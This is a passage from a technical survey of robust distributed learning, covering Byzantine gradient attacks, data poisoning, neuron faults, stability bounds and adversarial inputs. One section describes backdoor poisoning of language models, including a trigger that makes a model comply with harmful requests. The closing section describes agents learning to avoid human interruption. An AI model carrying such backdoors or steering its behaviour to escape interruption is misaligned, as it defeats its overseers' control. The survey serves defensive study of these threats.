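| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These accuracies come from the paper's introduction. Its results section gives different accuracy losses for FEMNIST, about 5 points for poisoned data and 2 for forged updates, so the figures for that dataset are uncertain.

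The plain average did well because the server rarely picked an attacker. On FEMNIST it picked 50 of the 34,000 participants in each round. If three of the 34,000 were attackers, it would pick one in only about two of the 500 rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that a single forged update then prevents any further learning. They report the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, which hides this failure. That measure is reasonable only if the organisers save earlier versions of the model and return to the best one.

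The result also depends on each round having few participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues write that a deployed system may pick up to 5,000 at a time. With rounds of that size, if 0.01% of participants were malicious, about 40% of rounds would include a forged update, and the plain average would fail almost immediately.

Their case for simple defences is stronger. In norm-bounding, the server shortens every update that exceeds a fixed length and then averages, which amounts to centred clipping with the guess fixed at zero. When 1% of participants were attackers, the attacks lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings, and norm-bounding did about as well as MultiKrum and the trimmed mean. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of participants sending forged updates, accuracy fell by less than 5 points with norm-bounding and did not fall with the other two rules. Limiting how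 much data each participant may use was also enough to make poisoned data nearly harmless.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider forged updates impractical when up to a hundred banks or hospitals train a model together, because an attacker would have to stay inside a professionally maintained system for a long time or persuade an organisation to break its contract. They tested only poisoned data in this setting and found that it had no effect, even with plain averaging.

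All these tests measure attacks on overall accuracy. The paper notes that mislabelled data can plant a backdoor despite the best defences. It also assumes that the operator keeps out fake accounts.

### The equivalence theorem

An attacker who poisons data is limited to gradients that a real data point can produce. The function $\max(x,y)$, for example, has a derivative of 0 or 1 with respect to each input, whatever the data, while an attacker who forges gradients can report 1,000. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) prove in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that this restriction does not protect the shared model when the losses are convex and the attacker can supply enough data.

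Their setting is personalised learning. Each of $N$ users has a local model $\theta_n$, and all of them share a global model $\rho$. Training minimises

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathcal L_n(\theta_n)+\lambda\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert\rho-\theta_n\rVert^2 .$$

The first sum measures how badly each local model fits its user's data. The second is a regularisation penalty that pulls the local models and the global model together. User $n$ sends the server only the gradient of its own penalty, $2\lambda(\rho-\theta_n)$.

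The theorem's main premise is that a user with enough data gets the model they want. Suppose a user labels data according to a preferred model, perhaps with some noise. Then for any distance $\varepsilon$ and any probability below 1, some number of data points must be enough to bring the user's local model within $\varepsilon$ of the preferred one with that probability, whatever fixed data the other users supply. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this local PAC\* learning, after "probably approximately correct" learning, and prove that linear and logistic regression satisfy it. They also argue that any good system should, because otherwise honest users have little reason to contribute. But the system has no way to distinguish a sincere preference from a strategic one, so an attacker can also obtain any local model.

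Given this premise, convex losses and a constant learning rate, the theorem states that two conditions are equivalent for any target model:

- The attacker can send gradients that settle to a limit and drive the global model to the target.
- For every $\varepsilon>0$, the attacker can supply a dataset that brings the global model within $\varepsilon$ of the target.

The proof goes through forged models. Suppose that a gradient attack has brought the global model to the target $\theta^\dagger$ and that the attacker now sends the same gradient $g$ in every round. A user whose local model is fixed at

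$$\theta^{\text{forged}}=\theta^\dagger-\frac{g}{2\lambda}$$

would send exactly $g$ at the target, so this forged model holds the global model in the same place. The attacker then labels a large amount of data according to the forged model. By the premise, training gives the attacker a local model close to the forged one, and the global model ends up close to the target. In the other direction, a gradient attacker can imitate any poisoned dataset by sending the gradients that the dataset would have produced.

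In the five-worker example from the first section, let $\lambda=1$, and suppose the four honest users have so much data that their local models stay at 2, 3, 4 and 7. The attacker wants a global model of −10. At −10, the honest gradients add up to −112, so the attacker has to send a gradient of 112 to cancel them, and the formula gives a forged model of $-10-56=-66$. The Byzantine worker sent the same value in the first section, but the attacker can now obtain it with data alone.

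For linear regression, Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that a single poisoned data point can do what forged gradients do. In the example, an input of 112 with the label −7,393 moves the global model to exactly −10. An outlier check would catch such a point, which has to become more extreme as the number of users $N$ grows. The attacker could instead supply points of ordinary size, but would need a number of them proportional to $N^2$.

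The theorem also extends the limits from the previous section to poisoned data. No algorithm can tolerate poisoning by half of the users. With $F$ poisoners among $N$ users, no algorithm can guarantee that the global model's distance from the average honest preference is less than $F/(N-F)$ times the largest disagreement between honest users. With two poisoners among ten users, that bound is a quarter of the largest disagreement.

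### Relabelling every digit

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST with a linear classifier. Ten honest users each held 6,000 images. One attacker wanted the global model to label every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on up to 9, which it would label as a 0.

The attacker first used forged gradients. It worked out the sum of the gradients the other users had sent from the last change in the global model, then sent the gradient that would cancel this sum and move the model to the target. The attack succeeded without access to the other users' data or messages.

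The attacker then replaced the forged gradients with 2,000 poisoned images, compared with 60,000 honest ones, and still made the model relabel every digit. Most random images would have revealed little about the forged model, so the attacker generated images close to the boundaries between digits, where each label carries the most information. Their pixel values were outside the valid range, so a simple check would have rejected them. The attack worked equally well with valid images but needed far more of them.

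This shows that an attacker doesn't need forged gradients, but it answers only part of the realism objection, because the attacker was one user in 11, about 90 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for poisoned data. Their limit on data per participant would also break the theorem's premise that a user can supply "enough" data. But the limit would have to cover the content of the data as well as the amount, because the attacker on MNIST supplied only a third as many images as each honest user.

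The two papers even draw opposite conclusions from a news report that Facebook removed 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019. Farhadkhani and colleagues take it as evidence that attackers can easily be numerous. Shejwalkar and colleagues in effect argue that a company with this problem should fix its identity checks before using federated learning. That is good advice for a keyboard app, but a social network that learns from its users' posts cannot easily wait.

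### What a smoothed penalty protects

The attack on the digits depends on the squared penalty. When the local models are fixed, this penalty makes the global model their average, while the plain distance $\lambda\lVert\rho-\theta_n\rVert$ makes it their geometric median and limits each local model's pull to $\lambda$. The plain distance has a kink at zero, which Farhadkhani and colleagues smooth out with

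$$\lambda\sqrt{1+\lVert\rho-\theta_n\rVert^2}.$$

The pull still never exceeds $\lambda$. In the five-user example, the smoothed penalty gives a global model of about 3.6 without the attacker and 3.0 with it. The result is practically the same whether the attacker's local model is −66 or −66 million.

In the MNIST test, the forged gradients that had worked against the squared penalty failed when the penalty was the plain distance. Farhadkhani and colleagues did not report the same test with poisoned images, but poisoned images act on the global model through the same penalty, so their pull on it is limited in the same way.

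The change prevents a single user from moving the global model wherever they like, but they can still bias it by a smaller amount. Farhadkhani and colleagues also note that users can still gain slightly under the geometric median by misreporting what they want.

### Neural networks and poison made fresh at every step

The theorem does not cover most neural networks. Swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not what the network computes, so there is no unique preferred model for a user's training to recover. The theorem applies only if all layers except the last are fixed and the attacker can produce an input with any chosen internal representation.

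Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, investigated the general case by experiment. They adapted gradient inversion, a technique that spies use to reconstruct private training images from the gradients that the images produced. Here the attacker starts from a malicious gradient and looks for images that would produce something similar:

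1. It computes the malicious gradient from its own sample of similar data.
2. It adjusts the pixels of its images, step by step, to bring their gradient closer to the malicious one.
3. After each adjustment, it moves any invalid pixel value back into the valid range.

Poisoned data may not be able to match a forged gradient closely, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers to adjust, while the gradient of the network in the main tests had 1.6 million.

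The attack nevertheless worked in some settings. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent and plain averaging, poisoning 1% of the images made three of four training runs diverge, leaving the models no better than guessing. Bouaziz and colleagues describe this as the first data poisoning to make a neural network useless. The successful images imitated the small constant shift from *A Little Is Enough*. At 1%, images that imitated a reversed gradient, or one at right angles to the honest average, slowed training only slightly.

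Forged gradients did more damage than poisoned images. At 1%, all three kinds of forged gradient also ruined training with Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales each update, but poisoned images only slowed it. Without an attack, the network reached its best accuracy of 67.1% after 4 passes through the data. With 20% of images poisoned to imitate a reversed gradient, it took 34 passes to reach 61.2%. Poisoned images could also ruin a small vision transformer trained with Adam, but only at a higher share.

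Bouaziz and colleagues also tested MultiKrum, treating each image's gradient as a worker's vector and assuming that up to 10% were bad. The table gives the share of poisoned images that MultiKrum selected:

| Poisoned share | Small constant shift | Reversed gradient | Right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 91% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 97% | 0.2% | 18% |
| 20% | 87% | 91% | 85% |

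In the last row, the attacker exceeds the 10% that MultiKrum was set to tolerate. Within that limit, MultiKrum removed nearly all the crude poison but let through most of the images that imitated a small shift. At 5%, these images drastically reduced accuracy. However, poison that MultiKrum selected was not guaranteed to work, and MultiKrum made training more robust overall while slightly reducing accuracy.

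These results assume a strong attacker. It knows the model's current weights, the optimiser and the aggregation rule, and makes new poisoned data for every training step. It does not see the honest images in the batch, but it has its own sample from the same distribution. Shejwalkar and colleagues had considered an attacker who knows the model but can only poison data, and dismissed the case because someone who can read the weights on a device can usually forge the update as well. The case could still matter if protected hardware guaranteed a correct computation but let the owner read the model and choose the data.

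The poisoned images were also less effective the more they had to resemble real ones, and stopping training early limited the damage. For a company that collects its data once and keeps its weights secret during training, the experiment shows that data capable of ruining the model can exist, but it doesn't show that an outsider could find such data.

### Poisoned documents in language-model training

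Language models learn from text that anyone can publish, and an attacker who publishes some of it normally cannot see the model during training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents such an attacker needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (words and word fragments). The aim was a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

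The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest at its standard amount of training data. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, rose by at least 50 after the trigger. The actual increases exceeded 200.

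They found the same pattern with other backdoors. When they resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether a trigger made it switch from English to German, even though the poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. In fine-tuning, the later stage that turns a model into an assistant, they used a trigger that made the model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share.

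This finding is consistent with that of Shejwalkar and colleagues, who measured overall accuracy, because a backdoor leaves ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. Clean documents that never contain the trigger also do little to remove the backdoor. But the finding does undermine the assumption that a tiny share of bad data must be harmless. Gibberish is a mild outcome, chosen because researchers can measure it during pretraining. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors in models that act as agents, including an attack aimed at remote code execution.

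A company that searches its data for documents containing strange triggers may still miss poisoned ones. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) show in *Winter Soldier* that a model can learn a secret that appears nowhere in its training text. Their purpose was defensive, to let the owner of a dataset plant such a secret and later check whether someone else's model has learned it.

The secret is a random prompt paired with a random response. The owner computes the gradient that would teach a model this pair, then searches for other texts whose gradients point in nearly the same direction. Tokens cannot be changed gradually as pixels can, so the search adjusts the probability of each possible token at each position and draws the final text from those probabilities.

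In one test, Bouaziz and colleagues planted four secrets, each with a one-token response, in a model with 360 million parameters, using poison that made up 0.003% of the training tokens. They then checked whether each response was among the model's most likely next tokens. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a model not trained on the poison has about a $3\times10^{-14}$ chance of ranking all four responses in its top 20. The poisoned model's result would be about that improbable without the poison. Longer responses in a model with 1.4 billion parameters gave even stronger evidence of poisoning, and the poison did not noticeably lower scores on standard benchmarks.

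Unlike the attacker on CIFAR-10, the dataset owner makes the poison once, using a different model, and needs to know only the target's architecture and tokeniser. The effect is correspondingly small. A secret response that appears among the top 20 tokens after a 256-token random prompt can identify a dataset but is far from enough to control a model.

### Whether aggregation rules could help a single company

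*Byzantine Machine Learning*, the 2026 paper on MultiKrum, cites these results to argue that robust aggregation matters even when no machines exchange gradients. Any training step averages the gradients of many examples, so a company could replace that average with a robust rule.

Applying the rule to the company's machines would achieve little, because random sampling spreads the poisoned documents across all of them. The company would have to compare the gradients of individual documents instead. For one training step with 1,000 documents and a model with 13 billion parameters, it would have to store 13 trillion numbers, or about 26 terabytes at two bytes each, and MultiKrum would compare almost 500,000 pairs of gradients.

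The guarantee would also be too weak. Suppose that one of the 1,000 documents is poisoned. Even a rule with the lowest possible robustness coefficient may make a squared error of $1/998$ of the honest variance. The plain average makes a smaller error than that unless the poisoned gradient is more than about 30 times as far from the honest average as a typical honest gradient. The 250 documents of Souly and colleagues could therefore have their effect even if every update met the best possible guarantee.

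A rule might still do better in practice than its guarantee, since gibberish may produce unusual gradients. But an honest participant's text in a rare language may produce them too, and the poisoned data that MultiKrum selected on CIFAR-10 shows that an attacker can design data to look ordinary.

The company could instead group documents by author or website and limit each group's influence. This would stop one source from supplying all 250 documents, but so would a cap on documents per source, which needs no extra gradient computations. Neither works if the attacker publishes under 250 names. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue for training only on data that known sources have cryptographically signed, which would make false names harder to use. They add that even authentic users have reasons to promote their own views and products.

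## Whether robust training yields a robust model

Signed data, caps on each source and robust aggregation limit what an attacker can put into training, but they do not guarantee that the finished model will work reliably. Training under attack can converge to a useless model, as it did with Krum. Even an accurate model can fail because one of its parts breaks, it does worse on new data than on its training data, or someone alters an input.

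El Mhamdi's *Robust Distributed Learning* distinguishes two levels of failure. At the coarse-grained level, a whole learner fails, as when a worker sends bad gradients. At the fine-grained level, a neuron or a connection between neurons fails inside one network. Aggregation rules address only the coarse-grained level.

On an ordinary computer, a neuron is a few numbers in memory and rarely fails alone, but neuromorphic chips build each neuron as a separate physical component. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2017) gives the example of a satellite chip with 150 neurons that may lose 50 of them to radiation over ten years. Engineers could not test every combination of 50 failed neurons, because there are about $2\times10^{40}$ of them.

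### Neither kind of robustness implies the other

Suppose that 100 neurons all output the same value $x$, and the network should output $x$ too. Network A multiplies each neuron's output by 1/100 and adds up the results. Network B gives the first neuron a weight of 1 and ignores the other 99. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) uses such a pair to illustrate the best and the worst fault tolerance. A loses 1% of its output if any one neuron stops, whereas B loses all of its output if the first neuron stops.

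Both networks fit the data perfectly, so training with a perfect aggregation rule could produce either. The gradient is the same for all 100 weights because only their sum matters, so training that starts with every weight at zero ends at A. Training that starts at B stays there, and protecting the gradients does not make B safer.

If the server takes the plain average, a single Byzantine worker can set every weight to −1/100, so that the network outputs $-x$. This network is always wrong, but losing a neuron still changes its output by only 1%. It therefore tolerates broken neurons as well as A does, even though an attacker controlled its training.

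### How far an error spreads from a failed neuron

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, bound the damage without testing every combination of failures. Their network has $L$ layers, with $N_l$ neurons in layer $l$, of which $f_l$ fail. Each working neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by the connection weights, adds them up and applies an activation function whose steepest slope is $K$. Let $w^{(l)}$ be the largest absolute weight on any connection into layer $l$, with $w^{(L+1)}$ for the connections into the final output, and let $C$ be the largest error that a failed neuron can send. The output then changes by at most

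$$\mathrm{Fep}=C\sum_{l=1}^{L} f_l\,K^{L-l}\,w^{(L+1)}\prod_{l'=l+1}^{L}(N_{l'}-f_{l'})\,w^{(l')}.$$

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call this quantity the forward error propagation. A crashed neuron sends 0 instead of its normal output, so $C=1$ for the sigmoid, an activation function whose values lie between 0 and 1.

Take a network with two layers of ten neurons and a sigmoid with slope 1/4. The weights are at most 0.5 into the second layer and 0.1 into the output. One neuron crashes in each layer:

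$$\mathrm{Fep}=\underbrace{1\cdot\tfrac14\cdot 0.1\cdot 9\cdot 0.5}_{\text{first layer}}+\underbrace{1\cdot 0.1}_{\text{second layer}}=0.2125.$$

The lost first-layer neuron changes the sum at each of the nine working second-layer neurons by at most 0.5, and so each neuron's output by at most 0.125. The network's output adds these nine errors with a weight of 0.1 each, so it changes by at most 0.1125. The lost second-layer neuron feeds the output directly and adds another 0.1 to this bound.

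Whether the network can tolerate this depends on its spare accuracy. If the application allows an error of 0.3 and the intact network has an error of at most 0.05, the margin is 0.25 and the network tolerates both crashes. With two crashes in the first layer and one in the second, the bound rises to 0.325 and the guarantee no longer holds. A network with no more neurons than its task requires has no margin, so a network's tolerance comes entirely from extra neurons.

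A Byzantine neuron, which may send any value, can corrupt a network's output just as a Byzantine worker can corrupt an average. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that no network tolerates even one such neuron if connections can carry values of any size, so they assume that each connection carries values of magnitude at most $C$. Their proof treats the value that the neuron sends as its error, which slightly understates the worst case, since a neuron that should send 1 but sends $-C$ is off by $C+1$.

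### Why the bound is loose for deep networks

Each layer between the failure and the output multiplies the bound by $K(N-f)w$. With 100 working neurons per layer, a slope of 1 and weights of up to 0.1, this factor is 10, so ten such layers multiply the bound on a single crash by ten billion.

The real error reaches the bound only if every connection has the largest weight, every neuron operates at its steepest slope, and all the errors have the same sign. In a trained network, most weights are much smaller than the largest, and errors of opposite sign partly cancel. El Mhamdi and colleagues tested small random networks of rectified linear neurons, whose output is zero for negative sums and proportional to positive ones. The error on the worst input was about a hundred times the average over inputs, even when they chose the most harmful neurons to crash for each input.

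They proposed a less pessimistic estimate that uses the average weight in each layer instead of the largest. In tests on handwritten digits, the measured errors stayed below this estimate, by the widest margin in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them. Checking every way of losing up to five of the 48 neurons on all 60,000 images took about $10^{11}$ runs and two months of computing.

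The averaged estimate is not a safe bound in general, although the paper presents it as one. Suppose the second layer has two neurons, one with weights of 1 on all its connections and the other with weights of 0. The average weight is then 0.5 both into and out of this layer. For a slope of 1 and one crash in the first layer, the estimate is $0.5\times2\times0.5=0.5$, but the crash can change the output by 1. The proof multiplies the average weights of successive layers, which underestimates the effect of a crash when neurons with large incoming weights also have large outgoing weights.

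El-Mhamdi and colleagues avoid the growth with depth by studying networks in which each neuron crashes independently with a small probability $p$, at most about one in a thousand. They also assume wide layers in which neighbouring neurons compute similar things, and a smooth activation function, which rules out rectified linear neurons. The variance of the output error is then of order $p/N$ for a layer of $N$ neurons, so wider layers are safer. In the example with 100 neurons and $p=0.001$, the typical deviation is about 0.003 for network A and 0.03 for network B.

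Once a single network's chance of exceeding the allowed error is below one third, El-Mhamdi and colleagues run several copies and take the median of their outputs. The chance that the median exceeds the allowed error falls exponentially with the number of copies. For a digit classifier with 500 neurons in its first layer, 20 copies were enough to bring that chance to one in 100,000. The median works here for the same reason it works among workers, but the guarantee covers random faults, not an adversary who chooses which neurons to break.

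### Stability and data the model has not seen

A model can fit its training data well and still do badly on new data from the same source. The difference between its error on the training data and its error on new data is the generalisation error. When workers reuse a fixed dataset, the theorems about stationary points do not bound this difference, because they concern only the loss on that dataset.

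One way to limit the generalisation error is to show that no single training example matters much. A training algorithm is *$\varepsilon$-uniformly stable* if, for any two collections of honest data that differ in one example, the expected losses of the two resulting models differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every possible test example. The expected generalisation error is then at most $\varepsilon$. An algorithm that memorises its examples is not stable for small $\varepsilon$, because replacing an example changes the model's answer on it.

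Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, ask how much stability an attacker can destroy. They assume convex, smooth losses whose gradients have length at most $M$. The server uses a rule called SMEA, which examines every group of $n-f$ vectors, finds the one whose variance in its worst direction is smallest, and averages it. With $p$ data points per worker, a learning rate $\gamma$ and $T$ rounds, training on poisoned data is uniformly stable with

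$$\varepsilon\le 2\gamma M^2T\left(\frac{f}{n-f}+\frac{1}{(n-f)p}\right).$$

For Byzantine workers, $\sqrt{\kappa}$ replaces the first fraction, where $\kappa$ is a version of the robustness coefficient that divides by the variance in the worst direction instead of the total variance. Boudou and colleagues also prove that the poisoning bound has the right order, and that Byzantine workers can cost at least the following, up to constants:

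$$\frac{f}{n-f}\ \text{ for poisoned data,}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}}\ \text{ for Byzantine workers when } f\ge\frac n3 .$$

With $n=20$ and $f=4$, the poisoning term is $4/16=0.25$. Because $f$ is less than a third of $n$, the square-root lower bound does not apply, and the proved range for Byzantine workers is $f/(n-2f)=0.33$ to $\sqrt{f/(n-f)}=0.5$. All three figures omit constant factors, so we cannot conclude from them that Byzantine workers do more harm at this proportion. With nine bad workers out of 20, the terms are 0.82 for poisoned data and at least 2.12 for Byzantine workers. In larger groups, the ratio of the Byzantine term to the poisoning term grows without limit as $f$ approaches half of $n$.

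More data hardly helps in either case. With $f=4$ and 1,000 data points per worker, the second term in the bracket is only 0.00006. The term caused by the attack does not depend on $p$.

### Why Byzantine workers do more harm to stability

A Byzantine worker can watch the honest gradients and react to a change in a single data point. Suppose three workers, one of them Byzantine, train a model with one parameter that starts at 0. Each honest worker holds ten data points and sends their average as its gradient, whatever the parameter's value. One honest worker sends 1 and the other sends −1, and the learning rate times the number of rounds is 1.

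The Byzantine worker sends 2. SMEA averages the closest pair, 1 and 2, so the parameter ends at −1.5. If one of the first worker's data points is changed from 1 to 0, that worker's gradient falls to 0.9. The Byzantine worker responds by sending an enormous number instead. SMEA discards it and averages 0.9 and −1, so the parameter ends at 0.05. Changing one data point out of 20 has therefore moved the parameter by 1.55. It would have moved by only 0.05 if the Byzantine worker had kept sending 2.

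A poisoner has to fix its data before training, and its gradient can be no larger than any other example's, but it can still exploit a near tie in the distances between gradients. Suppose that the honest workers send 0 and −1 and the poisoner's data produce 0.99. SMEA averages 0 and 0.99 because they are slightly closer together than 0 and −1, and the parameter ends at about −0.5. If one of the first worker's data points is changed from 0 to −1, that worker sends −0.1, which is closer to −1 than to 0.99. SMEA then averages −0.1 and −1, and the parameter ends at 0.55. This is a change of about 1.05, close to the limit of 1.1 that the theorem sets for poisoned data in this case.

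Instability does not always produce a large generalisation error, so Boudou and colleagues constructed a data distribution in which the two are proportional. They simulated training a one-parameter model for five rounds with 15 workers, of which one to seven were bad. Under the worst-case poisoning attack, the measured error closely matched the theoretical bound. A Byzantine attack, in which the bad workers sent the most extreme value that SMEA would still select, caused much more error, even when fewer than a third of the workers were bad. It remains unknown whether, below one third, the errors from the two kinds of attack differ by more than a constant factor.

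This experiment checks the mathematics rather than the behaviour of real networks. Earlier tests on images had often found lower test accuracy under forged gradients than under wrong labels, but the forged gradients may simply have been better designed attacks. The theorem shows that better design cannot fully explain the difference, at least for SMEA and a large share of bad workers. Boudou and colleagues suggest that workers use zero-knowledge proofs to show that their gradients come from data they committed to in advance, without revealing those data. A Byzantine worker could then do no more than poison its data, but the server would still need a robust rule to handle that.

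The result can be reconciled with the theorem of Farhadkhani and colleagues that poisoned data can do whatever forged gradients can. That theorem concerns where an attacker can drive the model and lets the attacker tailor the poison to the honest users' data, whereas stability concerns how much the outcome changes when an honest example changes and the poison does not. The earlier theorem also covers a penalty that lets each user pull on the model without limit, while Boudou and colleagues limit the length of every gradient that data can produce. An attacker may therefore be able to ruin a given model equally well with poisoned data or forged gradients, and still affect generalisation more with forged gradients.

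### Why a robust aggregate can carry a backdoor

Honest data rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so honest gradients give the server little information about how the model should respond to it.

The earlier example of a small constant shift, in which three Byzantine workers moved the median to 0.5 although the honest values averaged 0, shows how a backdoor can enter. Suppose the shifted parameter affects the average loss only on inputs with the trigger. The honest values then continue to average 0 wherever the parameter moves, so they never counteract the shift, as honest gradients eventually would in an attack on accuracy. At a learning rate of 0.01, the median moves the parameter by about 5 in 1,000 rounds.

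The aggregate stays within the honest spread in every round, so it satisfies the inequality that defines the robustness coefficient. The honest average gradient is zero with or without the backdoor, so both models are stationary points, and the final model also satisfies the guarantee for the end of training. Testing on ordinary data shows no loss of accuracy. Worker momentum narrows the spread and slows the attack, but it does not move the model away from the backdoor.

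The attack relies on variation among honest gradients to conceal the malicious change. If the trigger is a pixel that is black in every honest image, and black is encoded as zero, all honest gradients for the weights on that pixel are exactly zero. The median and the trimmed mean then return zero, provided that most workers are honest. Krum could let the change through because it compares whole vectors. Real triggers usually affect parameters that ordinary inputs also use, where honest gradients vary. *A Little Is Enough* reports that about a fifth of the workers could plant backdoors in image classifiers without lowering accuracy on ordinary inputs.

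In federated learning with plain averaging, far fewer attackers are enough. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), a malicious participant trains a model with a backdoor, then enlarges its update so that the backdoor survives the averaging. One such update could bring the shared model to 100% accuracy on the attacker's task. In a word-prediction system with 80,000 participants, eight attackers achieved 50% accuracy on that task, while an attack through poisoned data needed 400. Eight in 80,000 is 0.01%, the share of forged updates that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

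A limit on the length of updates would block the simplest version of this attack, but an attacker who returns in many rounds can use smaller updates. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2022) combines three defences. The server groups updates by direction and discards those outside the main group, shortens any long ones that remain, and adds random noise to counteract what is left of the backdoor. The first two steps reduce the noise required, which matters because noise also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. The grouping needs an honest majority and, like other outlier filters, may discard updates from honest participants with unusual data.

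### Altered inputs at test time

An attacker can also mislead a finished model by altering its inputs, without interfering with training. El Mhamdi's lectures list these evasion attacks as a separate class. The altered inputs are called adversarial examples, and the changes can be too small for a person to notice.

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and makes its decision based on whether the total is above or below zero. An attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every other pixel by the same amount. Each change raises the total by only 0.0001, but together they raise it by 1, which can easily reverse a decision based on a negative total.

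Adversarial examples exploit what a model learned by itself, so they can work even when every worker sent honest gradients computed on clean data and those gradients were combined without error. In that case, a better aggregation rule would produce the same vulnerable model. A backdoor, by contrast, needs an attacker during training.

A bound on the effect of an altered input runs into the same difficulty as the bound for failed neurons. For activation functions with a slope of at most 1, El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the standard limit

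$$\lVert y(x')-y(x)\rVert\le\lVert x'-x\rVert\prod_{l=1}^{L}\lVert W_l\rVert,$$

where $y(x)$ is the network's output for input $x$ and $\lVert W_l\rVert$ is the most that the weights of layer $l$ can stretch a vector. If each of ten layers can double a vector's length, the limit is 1,024 times the change in the input. This is too loose to certify most deep networks.

The usual defence against adversarial inputs is adversarial training, in which workers compute gradients on inputs altered to cause errors in the current model. This changes the loss that the workers minimise, but the server can still combine their gradients with a robust rule. A system that faces both Byzantine workers during training and adversarial inputs afterwards needs both defences, because each addresses a different attacker.

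The table matches each kind of failure with the guarantees discussed so far:

| Failure | Guarantee that covers it | Main condition or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Forged gradients | Robustness coefficient, with a convergence theorem | Fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine; an error remains if honest data differ |
| A large error in one parameter | Bulyan's bound on each coordinate | $n\ge4f+3$ and evenly spread noise |
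| Poisoned data | The same bounds as for forged gradients | A poisoner must count as one of the $f$ bad workers |
| Poor results on unseen data | Uniform stability | The main results assume convex losses; the bound grows with $f$ and the number of rounds |
| Failed neurons | Forward error propagation | Spare accuracy; very loose for deep networks |
| Backdoors | None of the aggregation guarantees | The update can lie within the honest spread |
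| Altered inputs at test time | None of the aggregation guarantees | Limits based on the weights are very loose for deep networks |

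## Interrupting agents that learn from one another

The attackers in the earlier sections forged gradients, poisoned data or altered inputs. When a system learns by acting, a person can also bias its training by occasionally taking over the controls. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues studied how to keep such interruptions from biasing what several of these systems learn, whether the person interrupts for good or malicious reasons.

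### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the *state* of its surroundings and takes an *action*. It then receives a number called the *reward* and observes the new state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest average total reward, where a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count less:

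$$r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2r_{t+2}+\cdots$$

Many algorithms keep a table with a *Q-value* $Q(s,a)$ for every state $s$ and action $a$. It estimates the total discounted reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and chooses well afterwards. In Q-learning, an agent that moves from $s$ to $s'$ and receives the reward $r$ updates one entry of the table:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big],$$

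where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose the entry is 5, the reward is 1, and the best Q-value in the new state is 10. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the bracket equals 10 and the entry rises to 5.5.

An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value might never discover a better one. To explore, agents therefore take a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and the highest-valued one otherwise. As training goes on, $\varepsilon$ falls toward zero.

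### Safe interruptibility for one agent

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, so it earns nothing. The average reward for an outdoor job falls to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors. To avoid this, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour rather than as part of the task. While interrupted, the agent follows a separate interruption policy, such as standing still. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if, whatever the interruptions during training, in the long run it learns a policy that would be optimal without further interruptions.

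### Two cars on a narrow road

El Mhamdi and colleagues use two self-driving cars to show why this is harder for several agents. Adam's car drives in front, and Bob's car follows on a road too narrow for overtaking. Both cars earn reward for speed and lose some for being too close to the vehicle ahead. Adam often takes control and brakes, but not when Bob's car is right behind him, because he fears a collision. Bob never interrupts his own car.

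Suppose that Bob's car earns 10 points a minute at full speed and 4 while Adam brakes, and loses 1 point a minute for following too closely. If Adam brakes half the time when the gap is wide but never when Bob's car is close behind, Bob's car averages 7 points at a safe distance and 9 close behind, so it learns to follow closely. Then, even when snow makes the road slippery and Adam wants to slow down, he doesn't dare to brake with Bob's car so close, although his controls still work.

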